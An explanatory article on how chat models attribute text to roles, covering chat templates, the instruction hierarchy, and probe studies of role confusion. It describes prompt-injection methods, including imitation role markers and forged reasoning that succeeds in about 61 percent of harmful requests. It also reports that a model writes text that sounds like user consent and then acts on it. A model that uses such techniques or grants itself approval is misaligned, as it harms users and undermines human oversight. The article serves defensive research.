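# Training language models to attribute text by its structural role rather than its style

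## How a chat model is told who wrote what

A chat model is a language model trained to take part in conversations. Its input mixes text from several sources: instructions from the company that runs the application, messages from the user, web pages or files fetched by software, and the model's own earlier replies. Role attribution is the task of telling these apart. The formatting around each piece of text records how it entered the conversation, while the wording is a less reliable clue. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models rely on the wording, so they can give text that merely sounds like the user the same authority as the user's own messages. Several research groups have tried to train models to use the formatting instead.

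### From messages to tokens

Every text-generating language model, including a chat model, continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, stored as numbers. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* describes how an application keeps the chat as a list of messages, each with a role and content, and converts the list into one token sequence before the model runs.

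*Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a sequence for Apertus, an open family of models from Swiss public institutions. A chat window would show a short exchange in which the user asks what the weather is in Bern and the model answers that it is 18 degrees Celsius and partly cloudy.

The model's input holds a good deal more. It begins with a marker that opens the system message, then a short text telling the model that it is Apertus 1.5 Omni, then a marker that closes the message. A developer message follows between its own markers. It switches on step-by-step reasoning and declares a weather tool that the model may call. Only now comes the user's question, again between an opening and a closing marker. The next marker opens the assistant's turn, and another opens the reasoning, where the model notes that the user wants the current weather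 and that it will call the tool. After the call itself, a short piece of structured data, comes the tool's output between two markers. One more marker ends the reasoning, and the sentence that the user will read comes last. All of this is one unbroken line. (Xu and colleagues use the example to show the whole format. The released models do not yet call tools while reasoning.)

Each slot in this line is a role. The usual roles are system, user, assistant, reasoning and tool, and some developers add others, such as the developer message in Apertus. The chat template is the fixed format that joins the messages and marks their boundaries, and a message's role tag is the markers and role name that label it. Templates can differ even between models built on the same base model, as Hugging Face shows with two examples. It warns that using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse. OpenAI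 likewise says that its open gpt-oss models will not work correctly without their own format. Many templates place an opening marker for the assistant's turn just before the model starts writing. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

Anyone can type characters that look like a marker, so developers need to protect the real ones. Most use special tokens, vocabulary entries that only the software can insert, when it applies the template. If the same characters appear in a user's message or a web page, the tokenizer (the program that turns text into tokens) splits them into several ordinary tokens. The real marker and the imitation look identical on a screen but are different numbers in the model's input. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives the example of a reasoning tag typed into Anthropic's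 model Claude, which could arrive as a bracket, a word and another bracket.

This protection depends on how the developer sets up the tokenizer. In Apertus 1.5, the markers around the reasoning are deliberately not special tokens, so that other programs can find the reasoning in the output. A plain-text spelling of the markers maps to the same numbers, and Xu and colleagues report that the two spellings repeatedly caused problems for their tools during development. They were stricter about the system slot. Their template always fills it, using an empty block or a default text if the developer supplies nothing, so that no user-controlled text can occupy it.

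Where special tokens work as intended, finding the role of a message is easy. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, explain that in the common kind of template, the role name comes directly after the latest special token. The name is an ordinary word such as "user" or "tool", and only its place after a special token makes it trustworthy. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, needs just two layers to find the role this way.

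### How role tags came about, and how models train on them

Role tags began as a trick that users discovered. Around 2020, as Ye and colleagues recount, GPT-3 might respond to the question "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?", since it was only continuing the text. People learned to write the question after the label "User:" and to end with the label "Assistant:". The training data contained enough dialogues for the model to supply an answer at that point. With ChatGPT, in 2022, software began to insert the labels. OpenAI released ChatML, a markup language for conversations, on March 2, 2023, according to Rickard's *ChatML and the ChatGPT API* (2023). The tool and reasoning roles came later, each to fix an immediate engineering problem. This formatting convention came to be used for security as well, although nobody had designed it for that.

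Training on conversations usually grades the model on its own turns alone. At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Developers multiply each term by a mask *m*, which is 1 for tokens the model is supposed to write and 0 for the rest:

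L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

In the Bern conversation, the reasoning, the tool call and the answer would count toward the loss, while the user's question and the temperature reading would be masked. A chat model has to read questions and tool results, but it should not invent them. Xu and colleagues introduced their markers around tool output so that it could be masked. Apertus had previously used plain brackets, which merge with neighboring characters into hundreds of different tokens, so the training software could not mask tool results reliably. With masking, the words of users and tools affect the loss only through the replies that follow, and no term in the formula directly measures whether the model has identified who sent a passage.

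### The instruction hierarchy and prompt injection

A text's role also sets its authority, meaning how far the model should act on instructions in it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, ranks system messages highest, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs and tool outputs. The model should still follow lower-ranking instructions that are compatible with higher-ranking ones. If the system message sets up a car salesman bot and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the model should comply. If the user says the bot is now a gardening helper, the model should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed. Wallace and colleagues note that a model that never followed lower-ranking instructions would be safe from hijacking but much less useful. For web pages and other tool results, however, they assumed that the model should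 ignore any instructions.

OpenAI has kept the principle. Under *Our approach to the Model Spec*, each instruction has an authority level, and when instructions conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher-level instruction. Some of OpenAI's own rules are fixed, and others are defaults that users or developers can override (*Model Spec*, 2025). OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) calls reliably ranking instructions in this way a key part of safe deployment.

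The reasoning role does not fit the hierarchy well. The hierarchy ranks a model's outputs below the user's messages, but reasoning is only useful if the model acts on its conclusions. Reasoning therefore has authority in practice, and Ye and colleagues regard it as more privileged than the user's text.

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that gets a model to follow instructions it should treat as data. In the opening example of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, a user asks an email assistant to read the latest message, which contains an order to forward the whole inbox to the message's sender, and the assistant obeys. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, compares this to SQL injection, in which a database executes commands that a visitor typed into a form. Willison argues that because software concatenates all text into a single stream, the model is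 "incapable" of considering where a token came from. That is a fair description of how models have behaved, but "incapable" is too strong, because the rule that Edelman and colleagues describe recovers the source from the stream.

### Style cues and structural cues

A model can infer the role of a passage from structural cues, which are markers and position, and from style cues, which are wording, tone, format and topic. Edelman and colleagues give simple examples of style cues: a short instruction probably comes from a user, and a block of JSON probably comes from a tool. Any writer can imitate a style, and can partly imitate structure by typing text that resembles a role tag. The imitation tag contains no special tokens, which are the only cue a writer cannot produce.

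In normal conversations, tags and style nearly always indicate the same role. People ask for things, often briefly and informally. Software returns records and numbers, and a model's reasoning has stock phrases such as "The user wants". You could delete every marker from the Bern conversation and still assign each piece to the right role. Ye and colleagues call tags and style "perfectly correlated" in labeled conversation data, which is a slight exaggeration because people do paste log files and old emails into their messages.

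### Provenance, authorship and authority

Pasted text shows that "who wrote this?" combines three questions. Provenance is the role through which text actually entered the input, authorship is who composed the words, and authority is how far the model should act on any instructions in them.

Suppose a model gave a user a long reply about moving a photo collection to a new disk. The user copies the reply into a new conversation, puts it in quotation marks and asks for a shorter version. The reply includes an instruction to delete the original photos, and the model in the new conversation has access to the user's files.

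The whole message has the user role, including the pasted reply, because the application puts the request and the reply between the same pair of markers. OpenAI's first *Model Spec* (2024) states explicitly that the application, not the model, sets the role.

A model wrote the pasted part, but no marker records this, so the only evidence is the passage's style and whatever the user says about it. Style is a good cue to who wrote the passage but a bad cue to which role delivered it.

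The role alone does not determine whether text has authority. When a user pastes a reply into a request, both have the user role, but only the request is an instruction to the model. OpenAI's 2024 rules, reproduced in the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, treated quoted text in any message, attachments and tool outputs as information rather than instructions, unless the unquoted part of the message gave them more authority. People often paste text without quotation marks, and the model then has to infer from the request where the pasted text begins and ends.

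A model that attributes by structure would shorten the reply, keep the advice about the originals if it matters, and delete nothing. It would not treat the reply as something it had said in this conversation, though it could still answer yes if asked whether the text sounds machine-written. A model that attributes by style might well return the same shorter text, which makes the error hard to notice in everyday use. The difference appears when the pasted text contains a claim that matters later, such as that the backup is complete and verified. A model that mistakes last week's reply for its own earlier turn then has a reason to skip checking the backup.

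The assistant role can also contain text that the model didn't write. Hugging Face documents a practice called prefilling, in which a developer writes the first words of the assistant's answer, or even of its reasoning, and the model continues from there. Text in the user role, meanwhile, need not be instructions for the model to follow. In a training example from Wallace and colleagues, the system message contains a request for the main verbs of some sentences, and the user's text contains an order to become a greeting bot, but the correct answer is the list of verbs.

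| Case | Provenance | Authorship | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| User pastes a model's old reply and asks for a shorter one | User | A model, for the pasted part | The request counts as an instruction; the pasted reply is material |
| Web page contains a command phrased like a user's | Tool | Whoever wrote the page | None; the command is data |
| Developer prefills the start of an answer | Assistant | The developer | The model continues from it as its own words |
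| Agent writes a sentence that reads like the user's consent | Assistant | The model | None as consent |

A command in a web page is the standard case of prompt injection, and Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model can resist it. The model may recognize the command as a familiar kind of attack, which fails once an attacker finds a new phrasing. Or it may use structural attribution, registering that the text arrived through the tool role, however it is phrased. Structural attribution is not sufficient alone, because a model can register the role correctly and still disregard the instruction hierarchy. When a model obeys an injected command, its behavior does not show whether it mistook the role or disregarded the hierarchy.

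The last row of the table concerns human approval. People commonly require an agent, a model that takes actions through tools, to ask before it does something consequential, such as deleting files or making a payment. The approval comes through the user role. According to Ye and colleagues, Claude is known to write text in its own turn that sounds like a user's command and then treat it as a real instruction in later turns. A model can therefore supply the approval it was meant to wait for, even with no attacker involved. An application can guard against this by checking for a real user message before it carries out the action. If the model judges whether the user has agreed, the safeguard depends on the model going by the role tag.

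## Why ordinary training data do not settle which cue a model learns

Tags and style rarely disagree in ordinary conversations, so a model that relies on tags and a model that relies on style give the same replies during training and have about equally low loss. They differ only on unusual inputs, such as a web page containing a sentence that sounds like a user's request. Edelman and colleagues therefore describe the problem as a failure of out-of-distribution generalization, meaning that the model does well on inputs like those it trained on and badly on other kinds.

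### Shortcut learning

Researchers call a rule that works only on familiar inputs a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. At least three rules fit these pictures: going by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules also work on new pictures with the same layout, so testing the network on those could not show which rule it had learned. When the researchers put the shapes in other places, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had learned to go by location.

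More data of the same kind would not have helped. Most photographs of cows also show grass, and the two would be just as correlated in a larger collection of such photographs. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that "data alone rarely constrains a model sufficiently". Which of the rules that fit the data a model learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning the assumptions built into its design.

*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) formalizes the problem. A model has to predict a label Y that is correlated with an attribute C in the training data, but the distribution P(C | Y) may change arbitrarily later. In the paper's medical example, Y is a patient's condition and C is the caregiver who wrote the notes. For role attribution, Y is the role and C is the style. Prompt injection is an especially bad case because an attacker can choose the style.

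The tag is a better guide than style to the source of a few ordinary messages, such as a pasted log file, or a message consisting only of "18", which could be a user's answer or a temperature reading. But a model can often identify the source of such messages from the rest of the conversation, without the tag. For instance, a tool result normally follows a tool call, and people tend to say why they are pasting a log.

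### A small network that can follow three rules

Edelman and colleagues make the argument precisely with a two-layer transformer whose weights they set by hand. While writing a reply, the transformer must classify the preceding message as coming from the user or from a tool. It can use any of three rules to do this, depending on a few settings.

It starts with a content score for every token, the log-likelihood ratio

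ℓ(x) = ln [P(x | user) / P(x | tool)]

Suppose "please" is 7.4 times as common in user messages as in tool results. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, so each "please" counts 2 points toward the user. If curly brackets are 7.4 times as common in tool results as in user messages, each one counts −2. A word equally common in both counts 0.

The first layer collects information from nearby tokens using attention, which computes a weighted average over earlier positions. The attention centers on the token just before each position and can be narrow or include several neighbors. At every position *j*, the layer stores the neighbors' average content score, Cⱼ, and records whether they include a real start marker or an imitation of one. At the marker that opens the reply, the neighbors are the last words of the preceding message, so the stored average sums up how that message sounds. At the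 word "user" or "tool", the stored values show whether the word follows a real marker, an imitation marker or ordinary text.

The second layer looks back over these values and computes one score:

z = Σ αⱼ [(1 − w) Cⱼ + w rⱼ]

Here αⱼ is the attention to position *j*, and rⱼ is +1 at the word "user", −1 at the word "tool" and 0 elsewhere. The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the role word counts relative to the content score. A positive total means user and a negative total means tool. The setting η determines how much an imitation marker counts when the layer looks for the latest role word. At η = 1 it counts as much as a real marker, and at η = 0 it is ignored.

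With *w* = 0 and attention on the marker that opens the reply, the network goes by content alone. With *w* = 1 and attention on role words that follow a marker, it goes by structure, and η decides whether imitation markers qualify. Edelman and colleagues compare the three rules on ordinary conversations and on three kinds of misleading input:

| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Misleading style only | Imitation marker only | Both together |
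|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Correct | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
| Any marker, real or imitated | Correct | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
| Real markers only | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The results for the two marker rules hold for every conversation up to a fixed length. The result for the content rule holds only with some probability, because a tool result may happen to contain many user-like words, but the error rate falls quickly as the evidence grows. If no token counts for more than 2 points and the average token contributes 1 point toward the right role, the proof limits the error to about 4 percent with 100 effective tokens of evidence and 0.2 percent with 200, as long as distractions from other tokens cancel no more than half of the signal. A content rule can therefore be nearly perfect on ordinary conversations of some length, which leaves little error for further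 training to correct.

The network can also mix content and structure. Let M be the largest number of points, in either direction, that any token can have. With attention on the correct role word, that word contributes at least *w*/2 in the right direction, while the content contributes at most (1 − *w*)M in the wrong one. The role word is sure to prevail if *w*/2 is larger than (1 − *w*)M, which rearranges to

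w > 2M / (1 + 2M)

For M = 2 the threshold is 0.8. At that weight the role word contributes at least 0.4 and the most misleading content possible contributes 0.4 against it, so the role word needs more than 0.8 of the weight before the network is guaranteed to ignore style. The threshold is higher if some words are more telling, reaching about 0.95 for M = 10. The bound is cautious because it assumes the most misleading content possible, and a network below the threshold may still be right on most inputs.

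A large *w* protects only against misleading style. If η is 1, the model may give all of that weight to a role word that an attacker typed after an imitation marker. Ordinary training does not correct this, because in conversations without imitation markers, changing η changes neither the role scores nor the loss. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, therefore gets no information about η.

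The construction proves that a correct rule fits into a very small network, so a lack of capacity does not explain why large models get roles wrong. Edelman and colleagues point out that it does not prove that training finds any of the three rules. They also chose the position features for the proof and assumed that each token is drawn independently, which is far from true of real language. However, when they trained small networks of the same depth, the networks moved from the content rule toward the any-marker rule, and a large model they fine-tuned showed a similar gap.

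### Counterfactual examples in earlier language research

If the data allow several rules, an obvious remedy is to add examples on which the rules disagree. Language researchers tried this well before anyone applied it to roles. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones, and the reverse, without unnecessary changes. Each rewrite reversed the verdict but kept the film and its genre, so the genre no longer predicted the verdict. The researchers hoped that classifiers trained on such pairs would separate real causes from coincidences and perform better on unfamiliar text.

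In early experiments, a small recurrent network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3 percent of original test reviews correctly but only 55.7 percent of rewritten ones. Training on both kinds raised these figures to 81.7 and 92.0 percent. But the rewritten test reviews came from the same procedure as the rewritten training reviews, so the improvement is only weak evidence that the network would do better on new kinds of text.

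Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran that harder test on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared 8,300 training examples that included counterfactual edits with 8,300 ordinary ones. Models trained on the edited set did no better on sentences from other sources, and did worse on test sentences with an irrelevant negation added. The edited set was less varied, with only about 70 percent as many distinct four-word sequences, since an edited sentence repeats most of the original.

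Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain much of this. Suppose the first sentence describes two children eating pizza and the second says that two children are eating something. A worker who changes "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence turns agreement into contradiction. Changing "two" to "three" would do the same, but if workers always edit the verb, the numbers look irrelevant and the model learns to disregard them. Joshi and He prove that, in a simple linear model, training finds the correct rule if the edits cover all the relevant features. If they cover less than about 77 percent of the relevant signal, the result is worse than with no edits.

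Their experiments fit this account. A model trained on edits that only insert words scored 79.3 percent on new insertions, while a model trained on ordinary data scored 74.9 percent. On edits that replace words, the first model scored 67.8 percent and the second 75.2 percent. With the number of examples held constant, training on more varied edits gave better results on outside data. The edits also strengthened an existing coincidental link between negation words and contradiction. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, also warns that counterfactual examples can introduce new spurious correlations.

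Later work has mostly tried to make the edits more varied. Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *CORE*, used a language model to write edits based on naturally occurring text, which improved results on unfamiliar data more than other augmentation did. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, allowed larger changes and in some settings outperformed edits made by hand. The benefit still shows mainly on counterfactual tests. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), accuracy on such tests rose from 62.8 to 74.6 percent, but accuracy on ordinary tests rose only from 87.2 to 88.4 percent. Most of this research concerns classifiers, and *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that counterfactual augmentation for fine-tuning large language models has received little attention.

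Role attribution should be an easier case than film reviews. The features that make a review positive are spread over many words, and a person has to find them. The true role of a message depends only on its tag. Software can change the role name in the tag with almost no effort and leave every other word alone, and the correct role is always known. This largely removes Joshi and He's main difficulty, which is that some relevant features go unedited. New coincidences are still a danger, because a model may learn to recognize the artificial examples instead of the tag.

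### The pretraining hypothesis

The order of training may explain why models that could learn either cue so often favor style. Models first go through pretraining, a long phase in which they learn to predict text from the web, books and other sources. Charles Ye, first author on *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, suspects in a forum comment, posted as charlescye, that role behaviors are "inherited heavily from pretraining" and hard to override afterwards.

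Pretraining text contains interviews, forum threads and, increasingly, copies of chatbot conversations. Knowing who is speaking makes the next word easier to predict, and pretraining normally uses no loss mask, so every speaker's words count toward the loss. The chat template's special tokens are usually absent from this text, which leaves wording and plain-text labels such as "User:" as the available cues. By the time chat training introduces the special tokens, the model should already have a way of telling speakers apart that works on nearly all the new examples, so little error is left to train it to use the tokens instead.

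Edelman and colleagues built the same idea into their small training experiment. In its pretraining phase, 90 percent of the conversations had no separators and 10 percent had imitation markers. The networks came to rely on content, but the proportions were assumed, so the result does not establish what happens in real pretraining. A direct test would compare two otherwise identical models, only one of them trained with reliable role markers from the start of pretraining. If the hypothesis is right, that model should depend less on style.

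### What the training data must contain

The table of rules shows which kind of example discourages each mistake. An example helps only if a wrong rule picks the wrong role and the correct reply depends on the role. When user and tool text is masked from the training loss, confusing two roles does not increase the loss if the reply is the same either way.

To rule out the content rule, training needs mismatched examples, in which the style suggests one role, the tag marks another, and the correct reply follows the tag. For example, a user might ask in English for a summary of a web page that contains the sentence "Give me the answer in French". The correct reply is a summary in English. Training also needs the opposite mismatch, with tool-like text in the user role. If every mismatched example were a tool result that sounded like a user, the model could learn to treat all doubtful text as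 tool output.

Such examples cannot rule out the any-marker rule, because it already gives the right answer on them. Ruling it out requires examples in which the text contains imitation markers and the reply follows the real ones. The text can be harmless, such as a programming tutorial that prints a chat template. The imitations should vary in form, or the model may learn to disregard only one particular spelling.

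A model trained on examples with either a misleading style or an imitation marker, but never both, may still learn a rule that mixes these cues with the real marker. Suppose the model adds up its evidence, giving 1.5 points to the real marker, 1 to style and 1 to an imitation marker. The real marker outweighs either false cue alone, but together they outweigh it by 2 to 1.5. Only examples that combine both false cues expose this rule.

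A model can also pass all these tests by refusing to act on suspicious text, whatever its role. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, point out that defense training usually puts attacks only in the user role, so it rewards this habit as much as learning roles. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modeled on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, then tested it on requests that the system message told it to refuse. Each test also included an instruction to ignore that restriction, in either the user message or the system message. The original model refused 100 percent of the time when the instruction was in the user message and 74 percent when it was in the system message, which has the authority to lift its own restriction. After fine-tuning, the figures were 99.8 and 99.2 percent, so the training had made the model less sensitive to roles.

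The remedy is to put the same text in different roles, with a different correct reply for each. In the example above, the sentence about French should also appear in the user's message, where the model should comply. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a related safeguard for reward models, which score answers during training. It adds examples that match two answers with an unrelated question and labels the answers a tie, so that the reward model does not learn to favor a feature such as bullet points whether or not it improves the answer.

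Even a careful dataset excludes only the wrong rules its designers thought of. Wang and colleagues found, for example, that models could identify the system role by how close text was to the start, and that training on examples with varied positions reduced the problem. They expect new shortcuts to appear in any training setup and consider this cycle of finding and fixing them fundamentally limited. Developers can generate as many mismatched examples as they want, but they have to test the model on kinds of mismatch that they left out of its training.

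## What probes of internal activations show about role perception

Researchers cannot tell from a model's replies whether it mistook the role of a command or disregarded the instruction hierarchy, so they also examine its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for every token at every layer. If the model keeps track of who is speaking, these numbers should differ between user text and tool text.

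Ye and colleagues measured the difference with role probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a token's activations which role the model assigns to it. They call it role confusion when a model treats text as coming from the wrong role.

### How a role probe works

To train such a probe, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of non-conversational web text for each model and placed every passage in each of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The five copies of a passage contain the same words, so only the tags can explain why their activations differ. A probe trained on ordinary conversations could learn style instead of tags, and a high score for reasoning would then only mean that the text sounds like reasoning.

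A probe could still infer the role from a passage's position. In many templates the assistant's answer follows a block of reasoning, which puts it further from the start of the input. Ye and colleagues filled that block with random text of varying length and placed matching filler before the passages in the other roles. They also discarded the tags' own activations, so the probe has to detect how the tags affect the words that follow.

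The probe multiplies the activations *h* by a set of weights for each role *r*, adds a constant, and converts the five sums into probabilities:

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ)

If the sum for reasoning is 2 and the other four sums are 0, the probability of reasoning is 7.4 / (7.4 + 4), or 65 percent. This is the token's reasoning score, which Ye and colleagues call "CoTness", after chain of thought. The other roles are scored the same way.

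They accepted a probe only if it accurately identified roles in neutral passages outside its training set and in ordinary, correctly tagged conversations, which it had never trained on.

### When style and tags disagree

The main demonstration uses one short conversation about growing tomatoes, with reasoning and answers by gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues ran the same words through the model with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside a single pair of user tags. The table gives the average score of each kind of text for its original role.

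| Text originally from | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |

The probe was trained only on the effect of tags, yet removing the tags barely changed its output, so style must affect the activations in much the same way as tags do. The result without tags is weaker evidence of this than the last column, because the probe has no option for "no role" and its five scores always add up to 100 percent. In the last column, the tags marked all the text as the user's, but the reasoning-style text had a user score of only 2 percent.

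The cue can be as small as a single token. In the format of gpt-oss-20b, reasoning begins directly after a marker, without a space. "The" without a space before it is a different token from "The" in the middle of a line, and the version without the space was enough on its own to strongly raise the reasoning score.

Because one conversation with one model is weak evidence, Ye and colleagues repeated the test with 200 real conversations and four open models. They kept the human messages but had each model write its own replies, so the assistant text would be in that model's style. They then put whole conversations inside tool tags, roughly as happens when a model retrieves a web page containing text that sounds like a user.

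| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

All figures are for text that users wrote. If tags determined the scores, the user score in tool tags would be near 0 and the tool score near 100. Text in the assistant's style was even less sensitive to tags and kept an assistant score of 85 to 98 percent inside tool tags. Style had more influence than tags from the early layers to the late ones.

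The tables show that style outweighs tags when the two conflict, but they don't support Ye and colleagues' broader conclusion that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space" (in the activations). The tags did have some effect. In gpt-oss-20b, the share of user text assigned to other roles rose from 0.3 to 12.4 percent. The probes also could not have learned anything if tags left no trace in the activations. Behavior depends on real markers too. With the wording held fixed, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that injected instructions succeeded 39 to 66 percentage points more often in three of four open model families when the markers around them were real special tokens.

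The system score depended on position in the way that the scores for other roles depend on style. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system message 100 tokens from the start. That message had a system score of about 5 percent, while untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100 percent. Wang and colleagues had already found the same reliance on position in the behavior of fine-tuned models. In 160 conflicts between a system instruction and a user instruction, the ratio of system score to user score predicted which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens in the input. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.

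A high reasoning score might reflect the kind of text the model predicts will come next, rather than role confusion. A passage that sounds like reasoning will probably continue that way, whatever its tags, and reasoning tags around a neutral passage would also lead a model to predict reasoning-style text. A model can make this prediction while correctly identifying the passage as text a user pasted. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing whether the score is connected to the model's behavior.

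### Role scores and the success of attacks

Ye and colleagues looked for this connection using forged reasoning, which is text in a user's message that imitates the model's own reasoning and concludes that a harmful request is acceptable. A model that recognized the text as the user's should examine the argument and reject it. They added forged reasoning to 313 harmful requests, which the tested models almost always refused without it.

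Another language model then rewrote each forgery, keeping the argument but removing the phrasing typical of the target model's reasoning. The success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. The quality of the argument mattered much less. Forgeries succeeded 60 percent of the time with absurd justifications and 63 percent with plausible ones.

The probe scores changed along with the attempts' success rate. In gpt-oss-20b, the average reasoning score was 79 percent for forged reasoning, 29 percent for the rewritten versions, and 68 percent for the model's genuine reasoning. Within a forged passage, the score started low and climbed as the model read on. We would expect this if the model accumulates evidence from wording, like the content rule in the small transformer that Edelman and colleagues built. When Ye and colleagues sorted all 626 attempts by reasoning score, the success rate rose from 9 percent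 in the lowest group to 90 percent in the highest.

That comparison mixes original and rewritten forgeries, which differ in many ways besides their score. A second experiment, on agents, is better controlled. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarize a web page containing an unauthorized command. The command stayed the same across 212 versions of the text around it. Some versions had plain-word labels identifying the speaker as a user, a tool or the assistant, others resembled the chat formats of other models, and some gave no indication of role. Ye and colleagues measured the user score of only the command, not the surrounding text.

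Versions that named the user as the speaker made up 24 percent of the total but all of the top 5 percent by user score. In 1,000 trials, the command succeeded 2 percent of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70 percent in the group with the highest.

The user score helps predict whether a command succeeds even when the declared role is known. Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts success from both, to check whether the score adds anything beyond the possible persuasive effect of naming the user. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and its coefficient was 6.01, so raising the score by 0.1 multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. For a command that the surrounding text attributes to a tool, the fitted chance of success is about 17 percent at a user score of 0.2 and 69 percent at 0.6.

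### Does role confusion cause the attacks to succeed?

The proposed explanation is that style changes the role the model perceives, which then changes whether the model complies. Rewriting the forgeries showed that wording affects compliance, but wording might affect compliance and the probe score separately. The score would then predict successful attacks even though what it measures did not contribute to them.

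Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who tests systems by attacking them), investigated this in August 2026 using gpt-oss-20b and a single consumer graphics card, and got main results in the same direction as the original paper's. Mogford accepted that the probe measures something real, but compared it to a thermometer, which shows who is ill even though cooling the thermometer doesn't cure them.

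A direct test is to change the model's internal state while leaving the text alone. In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of some direction *v* to the activations as the model runs:

h → h + αv

Mogford steered along the probe's reasoning direction, using 16 harmful questions, each with an original and a rewritten forgery. The reasoning score moved as intended, but compliance hardly changed. When steering brought the score to about 93 percent for both versions, the rewritten forgeries succeeded 25 percent of the time and the originals 75 percent. This seemed to show that the score does not affect compliance.

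A result like this is informative only if steering can change the outcome at all. As a positive control, Mogford computed the direction that separates successful attacks from refused ones and steered along it. Steering the rewritten forgeries toward compliance lowered their success rate from 25 to 19 percent, the opposite of the intended effect, and steering the originals toward refusal lowered theirs from 75 to 62 percent. With 16 questions, these are changes of one and two answers. Steering barely affected compliance in this setup, so its failure along the reasoning direction was uninformative, and Mogford withdrew the conclusion.

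Mogford then tried patching, which replaces a passage's activations with those from another run. Giving the original forgeries the activations of the rewritten ones reduced their success rate from 75 to 25 percent, but random changes of the same size reduced it just as much. Mogford also enlarged only the part of the difference that the role probe can detect, and the effect was indistinguishable from that of an equally large change in random directions. So although patching altered behavior, these experiments could not show that role was involved.

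Two observations inclined Mogford toward the view that the role probe's score correlates with a forgery's success without causing it. About 95 percent of the difference in activations between original and rewritten forgeries lies outside the directions the probe uses, and the score no longer predicted success among forgeries of the same style. Both are weak evidence. The remaining 5 percent may be what affects success, and a score that barely varies within one style cannot predict much even if it reflects the true cause.

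In a comment on Mogford's post, Charles Ye agreed with much of the analysis. Ye wrote that the probe's directions are downstream measurements of the model's role feature, not the place to control it. Steering experiments for the paper had also given good early results, but these were not robust. However, the paper's causal claim, that role confusion leads to successful attacks, does not require the probe's direction to be the cause.

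Ye's argument borrows the idea of an instrument from economics. When researchers cannot set a suspected cause directly, they look for something that shifts that cause and can affect the outcome only through it. In the agent experiment, the instrument is the text around the command, which changed both the user score and the success rate while the command stayed the same. Success cannot have influenced the score, because the score was measured before the model wrote anything. A hidden common cause would have to respond to real role tags on neutral text and to plain statements about who is speaking, and it would also have to influence compliance. Ye argues that anything meeting these conditions is either role identity or a component of it, but concedes that the argument is weaker for forged reasoning, since rewriting a passage changes many things at once.

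The assumption that the surrounding text matters only through perceived role may be wrong. That text might also make a command easier to notice in a long web page, or make it look like part of a code sample. The paper's regression does not solve this problem, because it relates success directly to the score instead of using an instrumental variable.

Authority is a candidate for the hidden common cause and meets all three of Ye's conditions. A model might represent "text to act on" instead of "text from the user". Both real user tags and a statement that the user is speaking would strengthen that representation. Ye could fairly call authority a component of role, but the difference matters for training because better attribution would not help a model that already identifies the source of a command correctly.

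Ye and colleagues have shown that style and declared roles change behavior, and that the probe score predicts the change before the model starts to write. Mogford has shown that two standard methods, at least in this small setup, cannot establish whether the internal feature behind the score causes the change. Role confusion remains the simplest explanation of the agent results, though no experiment has isolated it.

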